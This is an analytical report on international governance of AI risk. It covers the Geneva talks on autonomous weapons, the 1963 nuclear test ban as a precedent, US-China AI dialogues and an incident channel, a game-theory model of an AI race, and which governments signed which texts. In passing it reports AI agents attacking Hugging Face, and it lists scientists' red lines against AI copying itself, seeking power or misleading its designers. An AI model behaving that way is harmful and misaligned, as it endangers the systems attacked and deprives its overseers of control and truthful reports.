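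The calls on AI risk also had little influence on the convention. The Council began its work on AI in 2019, four years before the pause letter, and the text covers how governments and companies treat people when they use AI. It doesn't mention loss of human control or extinction.

### The researchers' letter of 2015

Autonomous weapons are the longest-running test of what a call from researchers can achieve. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, published an open letter asking for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. They warned that these weapons were years, not decades, away, would be cheap to mass-produce, and would set off an arms race.

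An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who switches on such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A drone whose pilot chooses each target is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI. The laws of war already apply to all autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, and it is doubtful whether a machine can make those judgements.

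Governments held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, before the letter and a year after campaigners launched the Stop Killer Robots coalition. The researchers gave the call for a ban more authority because they knew how to build the technology. In December 2016, 17 months after the letter, governments set up a formal group of governmental experts. This is a convening, the fourth of seven steps on the response scale, and governments are still on that step ten years later.

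The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Separate protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and campaigners want a new one on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats the Guardian's statement that the parties have passed no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. They did agree on a protocol in 2003, but it covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

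In 2019 the experts agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 governments gave them until 2026 to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The experts reached consensus on such elements in September 2026 and left that question open. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls their report heavily watered down and blames both governments. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the talks is detailed.

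Resolutions on autonomous weapons pass by very large majorities in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly passed its first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, supported a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but opposed a similar text in committee in November 2025, after a change of president.

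### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the weapons convention met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, held about every five years. Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating one within a year. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which summarises Reuters.

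Løvold followed the wording through the week as the majority gave ground.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", which would codify existing law and add new rules "where appropriate" |
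| Around midnight | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version just before 5:00. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and can recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Any such protocol would again need consensus.

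The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than it seems. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 the Assembly adopted the finished treaty. But that committee's task was to write a convention, while the Geneva mandate leaves open what kind of text to write and whether it will prohibit anything, and keeps the veto.

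Blame for the collapse is harder to divide. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian attributed it to Russian objections. Løvold's headline also names the United States, but in his account of the last night only Russia objects to specific words. American diplomats had reportedly weakened the text earlier in the week. Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it, so the public record may understate American opposition.

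Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding text was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, whose institute published the 2015 letter, complained that states had decided "it is sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", as quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

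Nakamitsu has a point, because the group previously had only to draft elements and now has to produce an instrument. But the 2015 signatories asked for a ban before the weapons existed, and it is mostly too late for that. Activists say armies have already used drones that can strike on their own, though only in a few conflicts and not widely. With each year of talks, more armies acquire weapons that they would have to give up under a ban.

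### The scientists' petition against nuclear tests

In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries, calling for an international agreement to stop all nuclear tests at once. They argued mainly that fallout, the radioactive material a test spreads around the world, damaged people's health and their children's genes. They also worried that more countries would get the bomb.

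The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing that November while they negotiated. The main obstacle was verification. Tests in the air left fallout that other countries could collect and analyse far from the site. An underground test left only a tremor, and seismologists could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. By early 1963, the Americans were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three.

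The governments resolved the dispute by leaving out the tests they could not verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground explosions as long as the debris stayed within the country's borders. The treaty provided for no inspectors and no new agency, since each government could check on the others with its own aircraft, ships and instruments. It entered into force on 10 October, only 66 days after it was signed.

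Fallout declined after the ban, so the petitioners got most of what they wanted on health, but they got very little on the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, almost all underground, and kept improving their weapons. France and China refused to sign. France kept testing in the air until 1974, and China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964, until 1980.

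The petition's influence is uncertain. The Soviet Union had proposed a test ban in 1955, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought it and the United States close to nuclear war, probably did more to produce a deal than any letter. President Kennedy did use the petitioners' argument about fallout when he presented the treaty to Americans, but many other scientists and worried parents were by then making the same argument. In 1960 a US Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling and demanded the names of people who had helped him collect signatures, which he refused to give.

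### Definitions

The nuclear test ban needed hardly any definition. It covered "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion", so a state could not avoid it by claiming that an explosion was for mining. The Council of Europe also adopted a broad definition for its AI treaty, covering any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Governments could accept this definition fairly easily because the treaty's duties are flexible.

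In the weapons talks, by contrast, the definition determines which weapons a country would have to give up. In 2018 China told the expert group what it considered an unacceptable autonomous weapon. The features it listed included that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, and that it could learn and extend its abilities beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a government can support a ban defined this way and still build nearly all the weapons that worry the Red Cross, which wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

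A ban on superintelligence would have the same problem, because its supporters already use two definitions. Governments with strong AI companies would have good reason to prefer the narrower one.

### Verification

An inspector might find no difference in hardware between a drone that waits for a person to approve each strike and one that does not, and a software update could turn the first into the second overnight. Even in current wars, according to Anews, public information does not always establish how much a human was involved in an attack. Limits on autonomy would therefore be harder to verify than a ban on underground nuclear tests, which at least produce seismic signals.

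Negotiators of a frontier AI treaty could copy the 1963 test ban and limit only what others can see from afar. Large data centres are the obvious candidate because their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment show up on satellite images. Such a treaty would be quicker to agree than one that needs inspectors inside companies. But developers would move to smaller or scattered sites and more efficient training methods, just as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. A limit on buildings also would not show what anyone is training in them.

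A partial limit can still be worth having, though.

### The consent of leading powers

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty succeeded without France and China because the countries that did most of the testing had written it. Most of the UN General Assembly supported the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, and it is in force, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. The Loop suggests that efforts to govern AI at the UN may run into the same difficulty.

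Løvold thinks that governments serious about autonomous weapons now have to pursue a treaty outside the Geneva talks. Campaigners and friendly governments did this with landmines after an earlier review conference disappointed them. The resulting 1997 treaty has more than 150 parties, and it made landmines much less acceptable even among countries that stayed out. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face similar pressure, probably sooner, because armies value these weapons more than they valued mines.

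Moving a treaty out of a forum that requires consensus does not always stop single states from blocking it. In 1996 India blocked a treaty banning all nuclear tests in the body that had negotiated it, which worked by consensus. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, including India, China and the United States, which still have not done so thirty years later.

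## The United States and China

Any treaty on frontier AI would need the United States and China, but the two governments distrust each other, and neither wants to slow down alone. They have reached a few understandings about AI since 2024, but these fall well short of what scientists from both countries have requested since 2023.

### Talks among scientists

Scientists from rival countries can speak fairly freely with each other because nothing they say commits their governments. The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) apply the same idea to AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first dialogue near Oxford in October 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group has met five times and issued a joint statement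 each time.

The table draws on the full statements in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) and in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). For the last two meetings, it uses the summaries in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

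| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold, outside audits, and immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines: AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers about any of these |
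| Venice, September 2024 | National authorities that can respond to AI incidents, a global contingency plan, a strong safety case before release, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluations, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" with an international body to coordinate standards |
| London, 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent people from using AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks |

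The Chinese signatories were close to the companies and officials the statements were meant to influence. Zhang Peng, head of Zhipu, signed the Beijing red lines two months before his company joined the Seoul commitments. The day after agreeing on the red lines, the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials at a private meeting. According to the organisers, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this did not commit them to anything.

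Of the scientists' requests, incident response is the most likely to have reached an official text. In Venice the scientists wanted national authorities to detect AI incidents and prepare a joint plan for severe ones. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for "early warning and emergency response systems", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Two months after Xi's speech, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up an incident channel. But MIRI also quotes China's UN ambassador asking for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" in July 2023, three months before the first dialogue. The dialogues therefore didn't introduce the idea to Beijing, though they may have kept it under discussion.

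The London declaration is even closer to what the two governments discussed. It warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states have now. Before the September summit, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48. But Bessent had worried about AI attacks on banks since at least the spring, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and no official appears to have cited the scientists.

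There is better evidence that the scientists influenced Chinese institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traces China's AI safety institute to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Its history includes senior Chinese figures attending the Bletchley summit and signing the extinction statement. MIRI lists Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi among the institute's leaders, and all three have signed IDAIS statements.

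### The understanding on nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments announced this in their summaries of the meeting rather than in a treaty. They gave up little by agreeing, since American policy already required human involvement in such decisions and neither leader had much reason to want AI to make them.

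The understanding has no means of verification, and neither country would let the other inspect its nuclear command systems. Even an officer who must approve a computer's recommendation may have very little control in practice if given only two minutes to decide. The scientists' red lines from that March did not mention nuclear launch decisions, so officials probably reached the idea on their own.

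### The Washington summit of September 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the "next exchange" due by November. It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The previous exchange was probably the talks on AI that negotiators had held a few days earlier during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September.

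The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement matched the White House's account on the main points, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two accounts differ more in emphasis. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but two months later Xi was still saying "artificial intelligence" in Chinese state media's English reports. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the channel covers ordinary models too.

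President Xi said AI must develop under human control (CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*), but President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He thought the Chinese wanted to stop American progress, and he claimed that the United States led by at least a year. Washington, then, sees the communication channel as a way to handle accidents while it tries to keep its lead.

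The fact sheet doesn't specify who will run the channel or which incidents count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold is much lower, since it would cover many break-ins that do almost no damage.

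Triolo added that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. China's rules already demand rapid reporting, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. The United States has no such federal law, so Washington might have nothing to pass on if a company did not disclose an incident. A government may also hesitate to warn a rival, because doing so would reveal what its country's models can do and how they failed.

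### Whether the November exchange took place

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. If that meeting counts, the exchange took place on time. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, though China's commerce ministry did announce that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The leaders had only about an hour and also discussed trade, Iran and Taiwan, so their meeting hardly amounts to the dedicated talks on AI that had been due that month.

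The direct line was also unfinished shortly before the meeting. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that, according to Bessent, the dialogue existed but the two countries "are establishing" the line. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would be more ambitious cooperation than an emergency contact.

The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, though "major" leaves open whether AI could act autonomously in smaller attacks. The Chinese state news agency quoted Xi on keeping AI under human control but did not report a military agreement.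 The public evidence for one is therefore mostly Bessent's television interview. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were reportedly weakening a text on autonomous weapons.

### China's principle and its new organisation

China's public reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile mainly because he proposed keeping advanced chips from the country. Xi's view of the danger of AI had been closer to Amodei's than Trump's was. In Shanghai that July, Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

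MIRI has collected similar statements by Chinese officials going back years. The collection is useful but one-sided, since MIRI wants to show that China would negotiate. The officials mostly call for international rules under the UN, and none of those quoted offers to limit what Chinese companies may build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington is promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. That may be true of governments, but the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a superintelligence plan with over $53 billion of investment.

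China has also set up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent body that follows the UN Charter. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

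The organisation can't have been a response to the calls of 2026, because *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's essay both came after the signing. A more likely motive is China's wish to lead its own forum. The organisation will do little to convey warnings to the US government as long as the United States rejects global governance of AI.

### The race as a two-player game

The usual objection to slowing AI development is that the other country would not slow down too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues tested this objection with a simple model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Most of the team work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The paper's conclusion suits that campaign, but anyone can check the formulas.

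In the model, two countries each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1 and, in the winner-takes-all version used here, losing safely is worth 0. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which harms both countries by an amount C. If the countries are evenly matched and moderately unsure whether superintelligence is possible (σ = 0.2), racing against a country that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 68%.

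If C = 1.5, losing control is one and a half times as bad as a safe win is good. A country that wins by racing then gets an average payoff of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.625. It wins 68% of the time against a pausing rival, so racing is worth about 0.42. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Own choice | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival races |
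|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Pause | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | Race | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | Pause | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | Race | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | Pause | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 2.5 | Race | 0.32 | 0.05 |

When C is 0.5, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both countries race and get 0.35, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that the companies face.

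At 1.5, each country's best choice is to copy its rival. Both would rather pause together, but a country that pauses while the other cheats gets only 0.17, so each may race out of fear. Roussel and colleagues call this "Trust". At 2.5, pausing is better even against a rival that races, because joining the race would add more danger than benefit. The best choice changes at about 0.76 and 2.16.

In the middle case, with C at 1, pausing is the better choice only if the rival is at least 70% likely to pause. With C at 1.5, a 30% chance is enough. A warning that makes leaders take loss of control more seriously can therefore make up for some missing trust. Inspections can increase trust enough to justify a pause even when leaders are less worried.

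The result changes if one country is well ahead. If the leader would win 80% of the time when both make the same choice, and C is 1.5, the leader does better by pausing whatever the other does. The laggard still races, though racing raises its payoff only from 0.20 to 0.22. Trump, by contrast, argues that a country in the lead should not slow down. His position makes sense in the model if he thinks losing control would do almost no harm, which fits his public remarks.

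Countries' willingness to pause also depends on how bad losing would be. If the loser still received 0.3, evenly matched countries would prefer a joint pause once C passed about 0.23, instead of 0.76. A government can therefore make a pause easier to reach by convincing its rival that second place is bearable.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders already see a higher cost, C, than they used to, citing the open letters, the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order. This is the weakest part of the argument, since Trump revoked that order and later summits dropped severe risk from their declarations. The model also has each country choose only once, gives both the same C, and treats each country as a single person. Real governments can pause for a month, watch the other side and start again, which should make trust easier to build, though elections may make it harder.

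### Verifying a limit on self-improvement

The two countries could trust each other more easily if each could see whether the other had slowed down. The use of AI to speed up AI research, the main worry of Amodei and the employees, is unusually hard to observe. A data centre used to answer customers' questions can also run AI agents that write better training code, and the two uses look the same from outside. A more efficient training method may be only a few pages of text.

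The speed is also hard to measure, because someone has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI, using internal records that a company would be very reluctant to show a foreign government. The Venice statement suggested combining independent audits, software logs and monitoring devices on the chips. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a Tsinghua scholar, proposes that scientists from both countries design checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets, but accepts that verification cannot remove politics entirely.

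The most detailed proposal comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
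| More than 16 top chips of 2025 in one place, worth about $500,000 | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Prohibited |

The upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of the threshold in California's safety law, and would have ruled out a model like DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Governments would find the chips through supply records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

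That check would catch a secret training run but not AI agents doing research, because the agents are existing models. Scher and colleagues therefore also need the ban on research, which would borrow from how countries restrict work on nuclear and chemical weapons. The comparison is a little optimistic, because a weapons programme needs materials that are hard to get, while small experiments on algorithms could run on the 16 chips that the agreement leaves unmonitored.

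They concede that the agreement would give up the American lead and could expose sensitive information, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. But they estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

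## Which countries sign what, and why responses differ

The United States and China compete over AI and distrust each other's motives, but both have endorsed some of the same international texts on it. Other governments' records are just as mixed. The table compares twelve governments on five texts: the declarations from the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi summits, the leaders' call of September 2026, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, the only one that can legally bind a state. The Paris column uses the list published with the AI Action Summit statement, and the September column uses the names on the Finnish president's website on the day of the launch.

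The last column gives the highest step on the response scale that each government had in force at home in early December 2026. Step 6 is a new institution or testing, and step 7 is a binding rule.

| Government | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | Leaders' call, September 2026 | Council of Europe convention | Highest domestic step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | Yes | No | Signed | 6: federal testing centre (7 until January 2025) |
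| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not open to it | 7: security assessment before many AI services launch |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes | No | Signed | 6: AI Security Institute |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the Commission | Ratified | 7: AI Act |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Through the EU | 7: AI Act |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through the EU | 7: AI Act |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed | 6: AI Safety Institute |
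| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 6: AI Safety Institute |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Signed | 6: AI Safety Institute; its 2025 AI law has no penalties |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not open to it | 7: AI Basic Act |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not open to it | 6: AI Safety Institute, a research network announced in 2025 |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not open to it | 6: AI Safety Institute |

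Australia helped to write the convention and has not signed. China, South Korea, India and Singapore can't sign it until it enters into force.

All twelve governments endorsed Bletchley and New Delhi, so those two columns don't help explain why governments differ. In the Paris column, only the United States and Britain differ from the rest. Most of the useful variation is in the September call, which five of the twelve backed at launch. Press reports, including Stanciuc's, usually listed six absent powers and left out South Korea, which was also absent despite having co-hosted the Seoul summit.

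Every government in the table scores 6 or 7, which seems generous, since these governments have mostly declined to do what the calls asked. The scale counts a government's steps regardless of what prompted them. China's rules on generative AI are largely about controlling content, for example, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act two years before the pause letter. The scores also don't reflect differences in effort. Britain spends about $80 million a year on its institute, while Australia plans to spend less than A$8 million a year on its institute.

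South Korea scores 7 for a law with a maximum fine of about $20,000, though it is not yet imposing fines. The United States scores 6, although in June 2026 it made Anthropic switch off two models for every customer. That order doesn't count as a rule in force because it applied to one company and lasted 18 days, but it was more forceful than anything South Korea has done under its law.

### The United States in Paris and New Delhi

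The US government refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025 and endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The president, his science adviser and the policy were the same both times, so the endorsement does not by itself show that the Trump administration had warmed to international cooperation on AI. According to MeriTalk, Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that Vice President Vance's Paris speech had "sought to refocus the AI conversation" from safety to opportunity.

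The New Delhi declaration no longer contained the references to "sustainable and inclusive AI" that American officials had reportedly disliked. It still acknowledged AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, but in terms of energy efficiency, which was already an American concern. The US Energy Department had warned the previous July that, without action, the country's grids would be unable to support the growth of data centres. Iran and Russia also endorsed the declaration, which suggests that it committed governments to little.

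The September call is a rough check on this reading. Norway and Finland included mandatory testing and a possible international institution in a new text, and the United States stayed out again. The American position had hardly changed in 19 months, while the texts had shifted towards it and then away. By then Gold thought the White House and its allies were "lonely" in insisting that American AI development must accelerate without government ground rules.

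Britain's decisions are harder to explain this way, because it refused to sign the Paris declaration but signed the New Delhi one, which was even weaker on national security. It may have signed because the United States did, or because refusing twice would have looked awkward for the country that started the summits. No minister has given either reason in public.

### Hosting the companies and needing their models

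A government whose economy depends on frontier developers has more to lose from outside controls than one that only buys their products. The United States is the obvious example, since Trump's main argument against a slowdown is that America is ahead. China also did not join the September call, even though its officials regularly ask for rules under the UN.

Canada has a frontier developer, Cohere, and has backed all five texts. In November it also signed President Macron's Paris Call, with Cohere among the ten companies that joined, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Cohere is far smaller than OpenAI or Google, so Canada may have less at stake. But a stake in the industry doesn't explain why Japan and India, which have no leading frontier developer to protect, were absent from the September call.

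China is an odd case because it regulates its own AI companies more closely than the United States does. Hosting AI companies may make a government wary of foreign oversight but not of domestic regulation.

Governments without leading models of their own worry about losing access to other countries' models. In June 2026, foreign nationals lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the US order. Days later, at the end of the G7 summit in Evian, Macron warned against "non-cooperation between democracies". He announced a platform for a few democracies to agree on common standards, with work due to finish in September, according to Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*. He also promised more investment in computing power so that France's own models could catch up within six to twelve months.

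The same worry had a different result in Britain, where Jonathan Reynolds cited the risk of losing American models as a reason not to legislate. An explanation that covers both signing a text and avoiding a law is hard to refute, so it is not very informative. Its one clear prediction is that dependent governments will avoid binding rules, but the EU passed the AI Act even though Europeans also rely mostly on American models and companies delay or withhold more releases there than in Britain. The EU can probably take that risk because few companies would give up a market of about 450 million people.

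### Legal tradition and changes of government

Legal tradition matches the domestic scores surprisingly well. In civil-law countries, legislatures set out general rules in codes, while common-law countries leave more to courts and existing regulators. The governments that score 7 all have mainly civil-law systems. Of the seven that score 6, all but Japan have common-law systems in most or all of their territory. South Korea wrote a single AI act covering the whole economy. Kratsios, by contrast, argued in New Delhi that "use-case and sector-specific regulation best allows adoption", and British and Australian ministers have also preferred to rely on existing regulators and laws.

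Japan is the exception to the match between civil law and binding AI rules. It has a civil code and passed a general AI law in 2025, but companies that ignore the law face no penalty. California and New York, which are common-law jurisdictions, have stricter rules on frontier models. The EU's AI Act also applies equally to Ireland, a common-law country, and Germany. Because the EU, France and Germany share that one law, only three governments in the table (China, South Korea and the EU) have separately adopted binding rules that are still in force. With so few cases, the match could easily be due to chance.

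American responses have varied partly because the government changed. Biden's officials endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and signed the Council of Europe convention. Within about three weeks of taking office, Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule and refused to sign the Paris statement.

South Korea kept its AI law through a much more dramatic change of government. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, 12 days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, voters elected his former opponent Lee Jae-myung in June, and the act took effect on schedule the following January. The most likely reason is that South Korea had a statute with broad support, whereas Biden had relied on an executive order. Britain has had three prime ministers from two parties since the Bletchley summit began, and none has passed a law on frontier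 AI.

Legal tradition is the best predictor of which countries have binding rules, and hosting leading companies helps explain why some did not sign the September call. A change of government seems to matter most where the previous government acted without its legislature. None of the four explanations accounts for why Australia signed in September and Japan did not, since both depend on American models, have similar testing institutes and have close ties to Washington.

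### Singapore

Singapore has about six million people and no leading AI company, but it has joined most of the international work on AI testing. At Bletchley it was one of ten countries in the UK government's separate session on safety testing. China and India endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not take part in that session. Six months later Singapore supported the Seoul statement on AI safety science, and it turned a university research centre into its AI safety institute.

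In 2025 Singapore's AI safety institute led an exercise in which several countries' institutes tested how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages. The subject suited a country with four official languages, and the exercise was useful because developers test their safeguards most thoroughly in English. Singapore was also one of the few governments that could have been an acceptable host to both the United States and China, and that April it hosted AI researchers from those and other countries, who agreed on a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus.

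Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed the leaders' call in September 2026. In a Facebook post quoted in CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, he said that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, and that governments should look for practical ways to "bring more countries along". Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, added that cooperation on safety needs practical work behind it, and found it "encouraging" that OpenAI had highlighted the Singaporean institute in an article on safety standards.

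Teo's remark suggests how a state of Singapore's size can have influence. Singapore can't easily dictate terms to OpenAI, but its engineers can develop tests that OpenAI and larger governments choose to use, which gives other countries a reason to include Singapore. By signing, Wong also supported rules that only larger markets could enforce. Singapore began this work two years before the calls of 2026, so the calls didn't prompt it, but they probably made it easier for Wong to sign.

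Wong may have given up very little by asking companies to accept mandatory testing before release, because the burden would fall mainly on American and Chinese developers. Singapore has relied on voluntary frameworks at home, though, and has worked hard to attract AI companies. According to The Straits Times, his first point was that Singapore wants to harness AI for the benefit of its people.

Both readings are probably right. If Singapore alone required tests by law, its residents might get new models later than their neighbours. If many countries required them, Singapore would be at no disadvantage. This is a reasonable argument for seeking an international rule before a national one, but almost every other government can make it too, and if all of them do, no country will be the first to require tests.

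### What a count of signatures misses

The EU, Germany and Canada have backed all five texts, if the EU's ratification of the convention counts for Germany. The United States, China, Britain, South Korea and India have each backed three. The number of texts a government has backed is almost no guide to its domestic rules. Canada has backed more than South Korea, but South Korea has an AI law, while Canada's bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended early. If we count the EU once and leave out France and Germany, governments with a binding rule and governments without one have both backed an average of 3.7 texts.

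Counting signatories also gives every state the same weight. By the UN experts' figures, the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Neither country signed the September call, so its signatories combined have no more than about 10%. Both countries endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, but neither text limits what a developer may build.

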